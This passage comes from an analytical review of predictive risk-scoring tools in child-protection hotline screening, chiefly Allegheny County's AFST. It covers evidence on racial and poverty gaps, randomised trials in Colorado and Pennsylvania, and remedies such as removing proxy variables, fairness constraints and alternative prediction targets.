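In Saxena and Guha's summary, the argument is that the developers' design decisions are in effect policy choices that escape democratic oversight. That is a fair description of the examples above, because no statistical test can settle how long an old jail term should count against a parent. But an audit of scores can't show how many families the county investigated because of these choices, since staff may have overruled the tool.

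### Whether staff correct the score

Cheng and colleagues tried to measure how much hotline staff in Allegheny County overrule the screening tool. They analysed four years of decisions and interviewed the staff who made them. They estimated that using the score alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the shares of Black and white children investigated, compared with 9 points in the staff's actual decisions. Staff said that they looked at the whole situation and made allowances for information the tool lacked.

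One of the researchers described sitting with a worker handling a report about a one-year-old. A relative had called to say that the house was filthy, the parents were using cocaine and nobody was watching the boy. The records showed earlier drug problems. But when someone visited, the house was clean, the mother had been sober for a year and the father had a job but said he was using again. A model based on old records would have data on the earlier drug problems but not on the clean house or the father's admission.

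In April 2022 the county's staff disputed the data, telling the researchers that the county used a different dataset and different preparation steps for its own analysis. One difference was that the researchers had lacked the county's marker for families it was already working with. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022) repeated the work with the county's version of the data and reached the same main conclusion.

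Rittenhouse and colleagues share the county's other objection, that the comparison is "purely theoretical" because people make the decisions. The estimate is still useful because decisions will move closer to what the score alone would produce if busy supervisors override the high-risk protocol less often or the county makes overrides harder.

For a time, a technical fault caused the AFST to show some miscalculated scores, which made it possible to test whether staff notice bad scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, found that staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones. It also found that decisions in general had moved closer to the scores since the tool was introduced, so staff were using the scores without always following them. The fault affected only a small share of reports, and most of the wrong scores were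 close to the right ones.

This is encouraging about random errors but much less so about bias. If a fault turns a 4 into a 17, the score doesn't match the family's records, which the screener has just read. If a score is too high because neighbours and police have reported the family too readily for years, the records will match it, and the screener would have to doubt the records themselves to notice the problem.

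### Before and after the AFST

The county commissioned the first evaluation of the tool's effect on decisions from Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince at Stanford University, who published it in 2019. They compared trends before the tool's launch in August 2016 with trends in the 17 months after it. According to Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023), staff became more accurate at choosing which children to investigate, but part of this gain faded. They became slightly less accurate at choosing which children to screen out. The share of reports that the county investigated stopped falling.

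According to the blog, the evaluators found no "large or consistent" differences in outcomes between racial groups. Later papers describe the same evaluation more favourably, as evidence of a narrower racial gap. The follow-up was so short that the evaluators had little chance of detecting a modest change in either direction.

Rittenhouse and colleagues had more data. The latest version of their study, which came out in July 2026, covers 79,725 reports made between January 2010 and September 2019, all of the GPS type that staff may choose whether to investigate. It counts a report as Black if it names at least one Black child. The method is difference-in-differences, which compares the racial gap after the tool's launch with the gap before it:

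change in gap = (B₁ − W₁) − (B₀ − W₀)

Before the tool was introduced, staff screened in reports about Black and white children at rates that differed by 10.9 percentage points. Afterward, the gap shrank by 3.3 points, or 31%.

Some of the original gap could reflect real differences between the reports. To compare like with like, the researchers used the tool's third version to calculate scores for all reports from 2013 onwards, including those from before the county had any tool. Among reports with the same score and similar allegations, the gap shrank from 6.4 points to 3.3, a fall of 48%. (In their 2023 version, Rittenhouse and colleagues put the two reductions at 19% and 46%.)

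These results can be set beside Cheng and colleagues' estimates:

| Who decides in Allegheny County | Racial gap in investigations | Estimated by |
|---|---|---|
| Staff before the AFST | 10.9 points | Rittenhouse and colleagues |
| Staff with the AFST | 7.6 points | Rittenhouse and colleagues |
| Staff with the AFST | 9 points | Cheng and colleagues |
| The AFST alone | 20 points | Cheng and colleagues |

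The studies used different samples, so their figures are only roughly comparable, but their findings do not contradict each other. The score was more unequal than the staff's decisions, and those decisions still became less unequal after staff started using the score.

The high-risk protocol seems to explain how the gap shrank. The gap fell most among reports scoring 18 to 20, from 9.2 points to 3.2. Before the tool, staff investigated high-scoring Black families more often than high-scoring white ones. The protocol's default pushes both groups towards investigation, which leaves less room for a difference between them. Overall investigation rates rose mainly among high-scoring reports, and Rittenhouse and colleagues think the tool disproportionately added investigations of white families whose children were at high risk of removal. So at least part of the gap closed because the county investigated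 more white families.

The racial gap in the share of reports followed by a removal within three months also shrank, by 1.7 percentage points from about 3.5. The researchers could use CPS reports as a comparison group for this estimate, because the county must investigate all of them whatever the score. If some other reform had reduced racial gaps throughout the agency, it should have affected those reports too. The 1.7-point reduction is significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than researchers usually apply.

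The result for the decision to investigate is less certain because it has no such comparison group, so another change around August 2016 could have produced it. In the year-by-year figures, the screening gap fell sharply when the tool was introduced and then rebounded, although it stayed lower among high-scoring reports.

To check whether the narrower gap left children worse off, the researchers counted two kinds of apparent mistake: reports that staff screened out although a child on the report went into foster care within six months, and investigations with no removal in that time, or with no substantiated allegation. The figures below are per 1,000 GPS reports, whether or not staff investigated them, so they are not false-positive rates in the usual sense.

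| Per 1,000 GPS reports | White, before | White, after | Black, before | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screened out, then a removal | 15.0 | 11.7 | 30.2 | 27.0 |
| Investigated, no removal | 370 | 356 | 428 | 412 |
| Investigated, nothing substantiated | 217 | 178 | 248 | 202 |

Every figure fell for both groups. Among reports scoring 18 to 20, however, investigations without a removal became more common. Rittenhouse and colleagues argue that such an investigation may still help a family, for instance by leading to services at home. It may also frighten the family needlessly, and the county's records do not distinguish between these outcomes.

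The calculation also assumes that caseworkers remove only children who have been maltreated. The researchers acknowledge this in a footnote and argue that the tool is unlikely to have changed the rate of wrongful removals, so the trend is informative even if the level is not. This argument is reasonable for the change over time but does not address the remaining gap, because the calculation would not detect a bias in removals that existed both before and after 2016.

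Rhema Vaithianathan and Emily Putnam-Hornstein, two of the paper's three authors, led the team that built the AFST. They disclose that the county paid them to build it, that they still work with the county on other projects, and that they have interests in a data-consulting company. Katherine Rittenhouse, the lead author, discloses no such ties. Her co-authors' ties don't make the results wrong, but researchers with no stake in the tool should repeat the analysis. They could apply to the county for the same data.

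Even a perfect hotline tool could remove only part of the racial gap in foster care placement. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite work in Michigan by E. Jason Baron and colleagues, who found that calls about Black children were 55% more likely to end in foster care than calls about white children with the same potential for future maltreatment. Hotline staff accounted for at most 19% of that difference.

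### A randomised trial in Colorado

In a before-and-after study, some other change could always explain what looks like the tool's effect. Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills avoided this problem in *Better Together?* by assigning families at random. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 in a large Colorado county, where teams of about five people meet each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. The teams could look up a score from 1 to 20 for half of the families but not for the other half. Families stayed in the same group if they were reported again.

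The score predicted placement within two years and was based mostly on earlier child-protection contact. It did not use the current allegation, so the team always had important information that was not in the model. Teams did not have to consult the score, but they recorded it in 73% of the cases where it was available.

The researchers then linked 4,681 children to statewide hospital records and counted the kinds of visits that doctors associate with maltreatment, starting 30 days after the first report.

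| Visits per 100 children | No score | Score available | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority admission | 54.3 | 47.4 | −13% | 0.11 |
| Injury | 16.6 | 13.2 | −21% | 0.07 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 13.7 | 12.1 | −12% | 0.34 |
| Drug or alcohol exposure | 7.9 | 4.5 | −44% | 0.06 |
| Assault or self-harm | 1.5 | 1.0 | −34% | 0.14 |
| Doctor recorded maltreatment | 1.2 | 1.0 | −16% | 0.59 |

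None of the six results is statistically significant on its own at the usual 0.05 level. All six outcomes fell, but this is weaker evidence than six independent falls would be, because one visit can count towards several outcomes. A combined index of the six fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The researchers had registered the six outcomes in advance but not the method of combining them. They report that other methods gave similar answers. The total number of hospital visits hardly changed, so families were probably not just avoiding hospitals.

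This trial is the best available evidence that a risk score can protect children, because the assignment was random and hospitals recorded the outcome. But it is only one trial, and its result is borderline. The analysis leaves out about a third of the randomised children, some because of a coding error in the assignment. The trial is also part of a research programme that Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein lead, though neither is an author.

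How the score helped is puzzling, because teams investigated 30% of families with or without it and having it did not lead them to investigate high scorers more often. It did change which families they chose. When a score was available, the children whom teams screened out later suffered slightly less harm, and caseworkers found an injury 85% more often among those investigated. Grimon and Mills suggest that teams with a score no longer had to piece together a long history and could concentrate on what had changed. The meeting notes give this some support, because teams with a score were more likely to mention siblings and custody, and to use words such as "new" and "prior".

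The racial result has received a lot of attention, but only 170 of the 4,681 children were Black. In the group without scores, teams investigated low-scoring Black children far more often than other low-scoring children. In the group with scores, the difference nearly vanished. Some subgroups in this comparison had as few as 23 children. In the analysis the researchers had registered in advance, the effect was smaller and could easily have been due to chance. They have also withdrawn an earlier claim of strong statistical evidence that the tool narrowed health gaps between groups, because the claim resulted from a software error.

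*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) describes a second trial, which had different results. It randomised 4,752 reports over 14 months in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, where supervisors used the scores to decide which cases needed closer attention. When supervisors had a score, children at the highest predicted risk received more services and went into foster care more often, while little changed for other children. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence that racial gaps widened.

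The fall in later reports could mean that children were safer, but some of it may follow automatically from the removals, because a child in foster care is no longer at home to be the subject of a new report about the parents. In Colorado, where the outcome was hospital visits, the number of removals did not detectably change, though the trial was too small to rule out a sizeable effect. Both trials indicate that access to a score can affect outcomes, but they differ on how, since supervisors in Northampton acted on the highest scores and teams in Colorado mostly did not.

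### What caseworkers do with the number

Martin Eiermann, Christopher Wildeman and colleagues recorded meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, at which teams discussed new reports, and analysed transcripts covering 207 reports. The teams spent an average of 12 minutes on each report: about three on the family's history, four and a half on the allegation, three on a first discussion and the rest on other matters. For reports in the group with access to scores, the teams looked up the score only at the end.

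When the score matched their decision, the workers took it as confirmation and moved on. One said of a 12, "That's a very neutral number for me." They usually found reasons to discount scores that didn't match. The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed what the team did. In one, the team took a second look at a report of physical abuse that lacked important details because the score was 16. In the other, they responded to a score of 20 by alerting colleagues who already had an open case on the child.

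The workers often had sensible reasons for rejecting scores. A family with no history would score low even if a child had just been injured. A score might count old allegations against a father even though the child no longer stayed overnight with him. In one suspected neglect case, the team screened out a family with a score of 19, after a worker pointed out that nothing in the report suggested the boy was malnourished.

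But the workers did not know much about the scores they were correcting. Some admitted that they had not read the training material or did not know which records went into the score. They assumed that a parent's criminal record raised it, although this tool did not use criminal records. It did use records of eligibility for public benefits. In the explanations that Eiermann and colleagues report, workers attributed surprisingly high scores to old reports, alcohol, allegations of sexual abuse and the ages of the children, but never to the family having claimed benefits.

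This seriously limits human override as a protection for poor families, because a worker can discount a benefit record only if she knows that the model counted it and roughly how much it added to the score. The screen in Douglas County showed workers a score and a chart of placement rates. The transcripts date from soon after the tool was introduced, so later staff may understand it better. Douglas County also ran a randomised trial of its tool, but the pandemic disrupted the trial, which was too small to detect effects on children.

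The transcripts also show that an agency's rules affect how much scores influence decisions. Scores changed few decisions in Douglas County, where a team could ignore them freely. In Allegheny County, a score of 18 changes the default, and a screener needs a supervisor's approval to depart from it. An audit of one county's tool may therefore be a poor guide to another's, even when the same developers built both.

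### Tools in Denmark and England

European researchers have also questioned whether the models work well enough to use at all. In 2024, at FAccT, the main academic conference on fairness in computing, Danish researchers presented an audit of an algorithm that helped caseworkers judge a child's risk of maltreatment. Local authorities had started using it without a formal evaluation. The researchers found information leakage, inappropriate proxies for maltreatment, inconsistent scores and age discrimination, among other flaws, and advised against using the algorithm.

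Leakage occurs when a model learns from information that would not be available at the time of a real decision. Suppose caseworkers fill in a certain box only after they have decided to remove a child. A model trained on completed files will use that box to predict removal almost perfectly in testing, but it will fail on new cases, where the box is still empty. The two mistakes in the AFST's original tests also inflated its published accuracy, though by much less.

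In England, the research centre What Works for Children's Social Care tested predictive models before anyone relied on them. It worked with four local authorities to build 32 models that predicted events such as a child's case becoming more serious. It set a minimum standard in advance and reported in 2020 that none of the models had met it. On average, a model was wrong six times out of ten when it flagged a child as at risk, and it missed four out of five of the children who were at risk.

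The AFST's high-risk flag looks better, though it was wrong slightly more than half the time and missed just under half of later placements. Part of the difference is that the English models predicted several less common events from the records of single councils, whereas about a fifth of the reports in Allegheny County's test led to a placement, and the county has an unusually rich data warehouse. Still, the pilot suggests that agencies with less extensive data may not match Allegheny's results.

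### Results for poorer families

Most of these studies, including New York City's internal audit, compare racial groups. The civil-liberties audit also examined disability. Hardly any of the studies compare richer and poorer families, although the main complaint about using benefit and neighbourhood records is that it penalises poverty.

A tool can narrow a racial gap without narrowing the gap between rich and poor. Suppose a county receives equal numbers of reports about four groups of families, and high scores are much more common among poor families. A new protocol then makes investigation the default for high scores. The invented figures show the share of each group that the county investigates.

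| | Before the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Poor Black families | 60% | 64% |
| Poor white families | 40% | 60% |
| Better-off Black families | 40% | 32% |
| Better-off white families | 30% | 28% |
| Gap between Black and white | 15 points | 4 points |
| Gap between poor and better-off | 15 points | 32 points |

The racial gap nearly closes because the county investigates many more poor white families. This would look like a success in an audit by race alone. It might be one if the extra investigations found children in danger, but the audit would not show that poor families of both races had borne the burden.

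*Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children* (Eiermann, 2024) compared investigations in 121 American counties before and after some of them adopted risk models. Confirmed findings of maltreatment became less common among Black and Hispanic children but more common among high-risk children and those from families of low socio-economic status. The study measured official findings, not maltreatment itself, so the increase could reflect harm that agencies had previously missed or closer attention to poor families. The counties used different tools in different ways, and the effects varied between counties.

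Of the studies of decisions described here, only the Colorado trial reports results by benefit receipt. About 64% of its children were in families that received SNAP. Without the score, these children were 0.11 standard deviations higher than other children on an index of hospital visits that suggest maltreatment. With the score available, the index fell by 0.07 for children on SNAP and by 0.01 for the rest, which cut the gap roughly in half. The poorer children appeared to benefit more, but the difference between the two groups' gains could easily be due to chance (p = 0.17).

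Grimon and Mills also estimated that if the county had decided by score alone, investigating the 30% of children with the highest scores, it would have investigated significantly more children on SNAP than staff did without the tool. They found no sign that the extra investigations would have reduced harm to these children more than the decisions teams made with the score available. This is an estimate rather than a trial result because the law did not allow the county to decide by score alone. It is still the most direct evidence available that relying only on a risk score can lead to more investigations of poor families than caseworkers' own decisions do, and that staff can limit this effect.

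The developers report that most of this model's predictive power came from earlier child-protection contact, so benefit records were probably not the main reason it gave poor families higher scores. If poor families have more of that contact, a model can score them higher without any direct measure of their income.

It is unknown whether staff in Allegheny County limit the score's influence in the same way. Rittenhouse and colleagues published their main results by race and none by income. The same method would work with SNAP receipt in place of race, since the county's data warehouse includes public-benefit records and the researchers have already calculated comparable scores back to 2013. SNAP receipt is an imperfect measure of poverty because some poor families don't claim benefits, but the analysis would show whether the high-risk protocol, which narrowed the gap between Black and white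 families, widened the gap between families receiving SNAP and other families.

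## Changing the model: removing proxies, new targets and fairness constraints

If a model scores poor families too high, the obvious remedy is to delete the variables that mark them as poor. Developers can also keep those variables but limit their influence, set different cut-offs for different groups, or train the model to predict a different outcome. Researchers have tried only some of these changes on child-protection data, and most of them make the model worse in some other way.

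### Deleting a proxy

When developers delete a variable and refit the model, the variables that remain take over part of its weight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives a weight of 0.5 to receiving a benefit and 0.2 to a birth that Medicaid paid for. Suppose too that 90% of families with a Medicaid birth receive the benefit, compared with 10% of other families. The difference, 0.8, is the slope that links the two records. If the developers delete the benefit record, the weight on a Medicaid birth becomes

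new weight = old weight + deleted weight × slope = 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6

Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. It happens because the birth record is now the best indicator in the model of who receives the benefit. The formula is exact for a weighted sum and approximate for models that convert the sum into a probability.

| Family | Sum with the benefit record | Sum after deleting it |
|---|---|---|
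| No benefit, no Medicaid birth | 0 | 0.05 |
| Benefit only | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Medicaid birth only | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| Benefit and Medicaid birth | 0.70 | 0.65 |

(The extra 0.05 is the deleted weight times the 10% of families without a Medicaid birth who receive the benefit.)

Families with both a Medicaid birth and a benefit record gain almost nothing when the benefit record is deleted. Families who had a Medicaid birth but don't receive the benefit, perhaps because they are now better off, lose the most. If 40% of births are Medicaid births, deleting the benefit record shrinks the average gap between families on the benefit and other families from 0.66 to 0.47, a reduction of less than a third.

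The revision of the AFST that removed its food-stamp and cash-welfare variables also added one for Medicaid births, which may have taken on some of their weight. Removing the Medicaid variable too would shift some of its weight to neighbourhood poverty, jail records and earlier reports.

### What benefit records add to accuracy

Comparing the AFST's two versions cannot show how the deletion affected accuracy. Vaithianathan and colleagues reported in 2019 that version 2 had an AUC of 0.76, compared with a published AUC of between 0.769 and 0.783 for version 1. But the split siblings had helped to inflate the version 1 figure. The corrected figure is 0.74, which means the AUC rose between versions.

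Neither comparison isolates the effect of the benefit records, because the team changed much else at the same time, including the fitting method. The change in method alone could outweigh all the others. On version 2's data, ordinary logistic regression had an AUC of 0.64, compared with 0.76 for LASSO.

A proper test fits the same kind of model to the same children with and without the records. Barmomanesh came close to this in New Zealand, using 54,111 children under 15 who were reported between April 2017 and March 2018. The models predicted whether, within four years, a child would have a finding of maltreatment, a formal family meeting or agreement, or another report that the agency accepted for further work. Barmomanesh added one source of records at a time and tested each LASSO model on 16,233 children held back from training.

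| Records used | AUC | Children classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Child protection and personal details | 0.707 | 66.2% |
| Plus benefits | 0.715 | 67.1% |
| Plus parents' criminal sentences and remand | 0.716 | 67.1% |
| Plus parents' mental health and addiction | 0.717 | 67.3% |
| Plus the census | 0.719 | 67.4% |

Benefit records provided about two-thirds of the total gain, but the total was small. With them, the model ranked about eight more of every 1,000 pairs of children correctly and classified about 145 more of the 16,233 children correctly. Even these figures may overstate the records' value, because Barmomanesh added them before the other outside sources, so their measured gain includes any improvement that the later sources could also have supplied. Removing benefit records from the full model would better test what an agency would lose without them.

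Adding benefit records did not widen the ethnic gap in false positives. The false-positive rate for Māori children fell from 65.6% to 63.1%, and the rate for the group made up mostly of European children stayed at 29.3%. However, Barmomanesh's models already used ethnicity as a predictor, so the benefit records were unlikely to act as a proxy for it. In a model without ethnicity, the same records might widen the gap. The thesis compares children by ethnicity, age and gender, but not by whether their families claimed benefits, so it does not show whether the gain in accuracy came with more errors for poor families.

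Deleting benefit records therefore seems to reduce accuracy only slightly when a model already has a detailed child-protection history. The loss could be larger for newborns, most of whom have no such history. The new federal pilots could provide more evidence, since the agencies have to re-examine their models' weights anyway and comparing the models with and without benefit records would add little work.

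### Using only records that exist for everyone

Allegheny County's programme for newborns, Hello Baby, follows a different rule. Its developers, Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and Benavides-Prado, excluded predictors that might be available for only some newborns, such as records of Medicaid-funded services (*Implementing the Hello Baby Prevention Program in Allegheny County*, 2020). The first version used 59 variables. The county's sources included birth certificates and its child-protection, homelessness and criminal-justice records, but the developers left out all physical and mental-health records because the county has them only for people with publicly funded care. Records of a mother's addiction treatment would therefore be left out whether she attended through Medicaid or paid privately.

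The developers tested the model on births from 2012 to 2015, before the programme existed. Vaithianathan, Benavides-Prado and colleagues (2025) reported an AUC of 0.93 in *Using a Predictive Risk Model to Prioritize Families for Prevention Services*. The programme offers its most intensive help to the 5% of newborns with the highest scores. The results per 1,000 births in the test data were roughly as follows.

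| | Removed from home by age three | Not removed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5% of scores | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Everyone else | 8 | 942 | 950 |
| Total | 18 | 982 | 1,000 |

The top 5% included 54% of the children whom the county later removed (the model's sensitivity, or recall). About 20% of the children in the top 5% were later removed (its positive predictive value, or precision). The published paper swaps the labels "recall" and "precision", but Dinh reports them correctly for what is evidently the same model.

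Hello Baby's AUC of 0.93 is not directly comparable with the AFST's 0.76, because the two tools rank different groups. Hello Baby ranks newborns, most of whom are at very low risk, and a model can easily rank them below a baby whose older siblings are already in care. The AFST ranks families who have already been reported. Despite its higher AUC, four out of five newborns in Hello Baby's top group stayed at home, compared with the children in slightly more than half of the reports that the AFST flagged.

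Leaving out Medicaid-funded services did not stop the model from flagging poor families disproportionately. Of the 52,520 mothers in the data, 14,562 (28%) were on Medicaid when their child was born, compared with 2,322 (88%) of the 2,626 whose babies scored in the top 5%. The model put about 16% of Medicaid births in the top 5% and 0.8% of other births, a twentyfold difference.

A database that could include anyone may still contain mostly poor people. Anyone can go to jail or ask for a place in a homeless shelter, but few well-off parents do. Every baby has a birth certificate, but it may record whether Medicaid paid for the delivery. The developers' rule corrects the unfairness that the county has records of only poor people's medical treatment, but it does not make the score independent of income and was not designed to. The 2025 paper does not include results for a version with the health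 records, so the effect of excluding them is unknown.

Vaithianathan and colleagues also asked whether the county needed a model. Many prevention programmes choose poor families or young mothers instead. They compared the 5% of births the model rated highest risk with 2,719 births chosen at random from Medicaid families, and with births to mothers aged 19 or under. Children in the model's top group were 5.5 times as likely as other children to die or nearly die from violence, an accident or maltreatment. For the two simpler rules, the figure was between 2.8 and 3.3.

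This is good evidence against using poverty alone to choose families for scarce services. It does not show that a model needs poverty-related variables, because the researchers did not compare the model with a version that lacked them. A random draw from more than a quarter of all births is also a weak comparison, and a rule such as "on Medicaid, and a sibling has been in care" would have been a harder test. The researchers estimate that the model could make prevention seven times as cost-effective as an indicator of poverty would, but only if the services work for families with such serious problems, which is not yet known.

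Oregon's hotline tool used only the child-welfare agency's own records, according to PBS's *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases*. This excluded data taken directly from benefit offices and jails. But if poor families have had more contact with child protection, their scores will still be higher, as the Colorado estimates in *Better Together?* suggest.

### Averaging out a sensitive variable

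In 2011, the economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor proposed a way to stop other variables from taking over a deleted variable's weight. Developers first fit the model with the sensitive variable included, so that the other variables' weights don't absorb its effect. They then score every family as if it had the average value of the sensitive variable.

In the earlier example, 42% of all families receive the benefit, so each family's sum includes 0.5 × 0.42, or 0.21, whether or not the family claims it. A Medicaid birth still adds 0.2, as in the full model, instead of the 0.6 it adds if the developers delete the benefit record. The average gap between families on the benefit and other families falls to 0.16, compared with 0.47 if the record is deleted.

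This method reduces accuracy more than deletion does because it is designed to stop the model from using the birth record to guess who is on the benefit. If families on the benefit really are more dangerous for their children, their scores will be too low. If the weight of 0.5 instead arose because officials watch these families more closely, the model becomes less accurate at predicting official attention, which an agency should welcome.

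Averaging also works only for variables the developers have measured. Poverty among families who don't claim the benefit can still raise the weights on other variables, such as living in a poor ZIP code, and averaging doesn't correct those weights.

No one seems to have published a test of this method on child-protection data. A test would be easy to run in New Zealand, where Barmomanesh's data include both ethnicity and benefit receipt. It would need to report how many children with later injuries dropped out of the high-risk group, as well as the change in AUC.

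### Different thresholds for different groups

An agency can change the score at which it acts instead of changing the model's weights. It might flag children in one group at a predicted risk of 3% and children in another at 6%. This makes sense if the records overstate the risk to children in the second group.

In the earlier example of equal harm but unequal records, the model predicted risks of 3% for group A and 6% for group B, because the agency detected 30% of the harm in one and 60% in the other. If there are no false findings, dividing each prediction by the group's detection rate recovers the true risk:

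- group A: 3% ÷ 0.3 = 10%
- group B: 6% ÷ 0.6 = 10%.

Setting group B's threshold twice as high as group A's has the same effect. But the agency would need to know the detection rates, which it cannot learn from its own records. If children in group B were really in twice as much danger, the tool would miss some of them because of the higher threshold while flagging safer children in group A.

Oregon's "fairness correction", which aimed to offset racial bias, was the best-known attempt to adjust a child-welfare score in use. Oregon DHS, the state's human-services department, described its purpose as preventing "the automation and continuation of decision inequity" and concluded that the tool could make screening more effective and more equitable. That conclusion was about the tool's design, and the correction's effect on real investigations remains unclear. The state stopped using the tool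 in 2022.

An agency could also set a higher threshold for families on benefits. That would reverse the incentive described earlier, because claiming a benefit would reduce a family's chance of being investigated. It would also be hard to justify in an individual case. A screener would have to defend responding differently to two children with the same predicted risk because one child's mother received food stamps.

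### Equalising errors during training

Developers ordinarily fit a model by choosing the weights that give the smallest prediction error. In constrained fitting, they also limit how much groups may differ in how often the model flags them or how often it is wrong about them. They then look for the most accurate weights within those limits.

Barmomanesh added fairness constraints after finding that better software did not make the predictions fairer. The most accurate model, XGBoost, had an AUC of 0.739, but it still wrongly flagged 63% of Māori children without a later event, compared with 32% of other children. Barmomanesh then fitted a logistic regression that limited the gaps between groups in flag rates, false-positive rates and sensitivity. The aim was for one group's rate to be at least 80% of the other's, a common rule of thumb.

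The figures below are the published rates converted to numbers per 1,000 children in each group. "Event" means any of the three outcomes the model predicted.

| | Māori, ordinary model | Māori, constrained model | Others, ordinary model | Others, constrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, later event | 546 | 503 | 326 | 376 |
| Flagged, no event | 225 | 187 | 156 | 210 |
| Not flagged, later event | 91 | 134 | 184 | 134 |
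| False-positive rate | 62% | 52% | 32% | 43% |
| Share of flags followed by an event | 71% | 73% | 68% | 64% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed. The AUC fell from 0.719 to 0.712, and the share of children the model classified correctly fell from 67.3% to 66.8%. When Barmomanesh applied the constrained model to 53,997 children reported a year later, it still just met the 80% rule for false positives.

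These averages don't show how substantially the constraint changed the mistakes made in each group. For every 1,000 Māori children, the constrained model made 38 fewer false alarms but missed 43 more children who had a later event. For every 1,000 other children, it caught 50 more who had a later event but made 54 more false alarms. In the ordinary model, 71% of flags on Māori children and 68% of flags on other children were correct. The constraint widened this gap from three points to nine, which illustrates the conflict between equal error rates and calibration.

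How serious it is to miss these 43 children depends on how the outcome was defined. One of the three events that counted was another report that the agency accepted, so a child could count as "missed" because officials had kept watching the family. The constrained model may be more accurate than measured if officials intervene too readily with Māori families, but if they do not, it fails to identify Māori children who need help.

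The constraint also raised the false-positive rate for Pacific children, whom Barmomanesh had grouped with all other non-Māori children. It rose from 44% to 56%, which was higher than the new rate for Māori children. Barmomanesh concluded that the change had not harmed Pacific children, partly because the model now caught 77% of those with a later event, up from 67%, and partly because social workers' decisions had a false-positive rate of 58%. Those points are fair, but Pacific families with no later event became more likely to be wrongly flagged so that the average for all non-Māori families could move closer to the Māori average.

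The same method could equalise errors between families who claim benefits and families who don't, since it only needs a variable that divides children into two groups. In *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2021) interviewed eight social workers and social-work students and four parents about whether that would be fair. The participants explored artificial cases modelled on Allegheny County's data and answered questions about three fairness rules for each of five characteristics, including race and the use of public assistance.

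Eight of the 12 participants thought that a fair model should be equally accurate for people who use public assistance and people who don't. The published totals imply that only five wanted the model to ignore public assistance. Many of those eight would still accept some inequality rather than make the model less accurate overall. The sample was tiny, and the researchers did not recruit parents for their experience of an investigation, so the study is weak evidence about what affected families want. But it suggests that people who think through examples may not see deleting a sensitive variable as the natural solution.

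### Choosing a different target

None of the remedies so far change what the model predicts. If poor children are placed more often than the danger to them warrants, a model that predicts placement will overstate their risk. The developers could instead train the model to predict injuries, deaths or findings of severe abuse.

The main obstacle to using deaths and near-deaths as the target is that they are rare. According to Dinh, the developers of Allegheny's model for newborns tried several targets, including new reports, opened cases and removals for physical abuse only, and followed children for one, two or three years before settling on removal by age three. The training data covered 39,365 births. At the overall rates, these would include about 710 removals but only about 70 deaths or near-deaths from violence, accidents or maltreatment. With 459 candidate variables and so few deaths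 or near-deaths, many variables would seem to predict them by chance.

They therefore trained the model on removals and used deaths and near-deaths as a check. The result was encouraging, but the two outcomes differ substantially. A relative risk of 5.5 means that the top 5% of scores included about 23% of the deaths and near-deaths, compared with 54% of the removals. Even in this group, only about eight children in 1,000 died or nearly died.

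Hospital injuries are more common than deaths and do not require a caseworker's decision. They could be a reasonable target where an agency can link its records to a hospital that serves both rich and poor children. But doctors decide which injuries look suspicious, and they may suspect poor parents more readily. A model trained on injuries would also miss most neglect. Some critics would welcome that, because neglect is the type of maltreatment most closely linked to poverty. Others would object that the model would miss young children whose parents leave them alone for days but who never go to hospital with an injury.

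New York City's target, a finding of physical or sexual abuse, is a compromise. It probably makes the model somewhat less accurate, since the early New Zealand model predicted neglect much better than abuse.

Even small choices about the target can affect fairness. Barmomanesh compared outcomes over two, three and four years, using slightly different samples because older children could not be followed for as long. The four-year model had the highest AUC, at 0.721, compared with 0.720 for the three-year model. But the three-year model was more evenly calibrated across ethnic groups. Its average calibration error differed by 1.2 percentage points between the best- and worst-calibrated groups, compared with 1.9 points for the four-year model. Barmomanesh chose four years, mainly for accuracy, but an agency that cared most about ethnic fairness could reasonably have chosen three.

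### Letting old records expire

A model can also forget. The developers could replace the AFST's permanent "ever" variables with counts over the past two years, or let each event's influence fade gradually:

current weight = original weight × ½^(years since the event ÷ half-life)

If a report's weight halves every two years, it falls to an eighth after six years and about 1% after 13. A parent with no reports for ten years would score almost the same as one with no history. This particularly helps poor families if they have had more minor reports over the years. It also gives parents a way to lower their scores.

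Leaving out old records could remove important information from a model. A mother's conviction for badly injuring an older child may still matter after ten years, especially if she has a new baby. Developers could handle this by reducing the weight of different records at different rates, so that a dismissed report soon counts for little and a confirmed serious injury keeps almost all its weight. To estimate the effect on accuracy, they would only need to refit the model without the "ever" variables, which record whether something has ever happened, and compare the two versions on cases held back from training.

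Letting old records expire does little about current disadvantage. A family that claims benefits today, lives in a poor area and had a report last month would score as high as before. Expiry also cannot stop the cycle in which attention leads to new reports, although it limits how long each report keeps the cycle going.

### Predicting what happens without intervention

Hotline staff want to know what will happen to a child if they do nothing. A standard model does not predict this, because its training data include families whom the agency helped.

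Suppose 100 reported families have a record of addiction and 100 do not. Without an investigation, 40% of the families with an addiction record and 20% of the others would be reported again. Investigated families get help, and their rate falls to 10% in both groups. The agency investigates 80 of the families with an addiction record and 10 of the others.

| | Addiction record | No addiction record |
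|---|---|---|
| Investigated, then reported again | 8 of 80 | 1 of 10 |
| Not investigated, then reported again | 8 of 20 | 18 of 90 |
| Rate that a standard model learns | 16% | 19% |
| Rate without an investigation | 40% | 20% |

The standard model ranks the families with an addiction record as safer, although without help they would be at twice the risk. A counterfactual model predicts what would happen without intervention by learning from the families the agency left alone. In this example, it would learn the correct rates of 40% and 20%.

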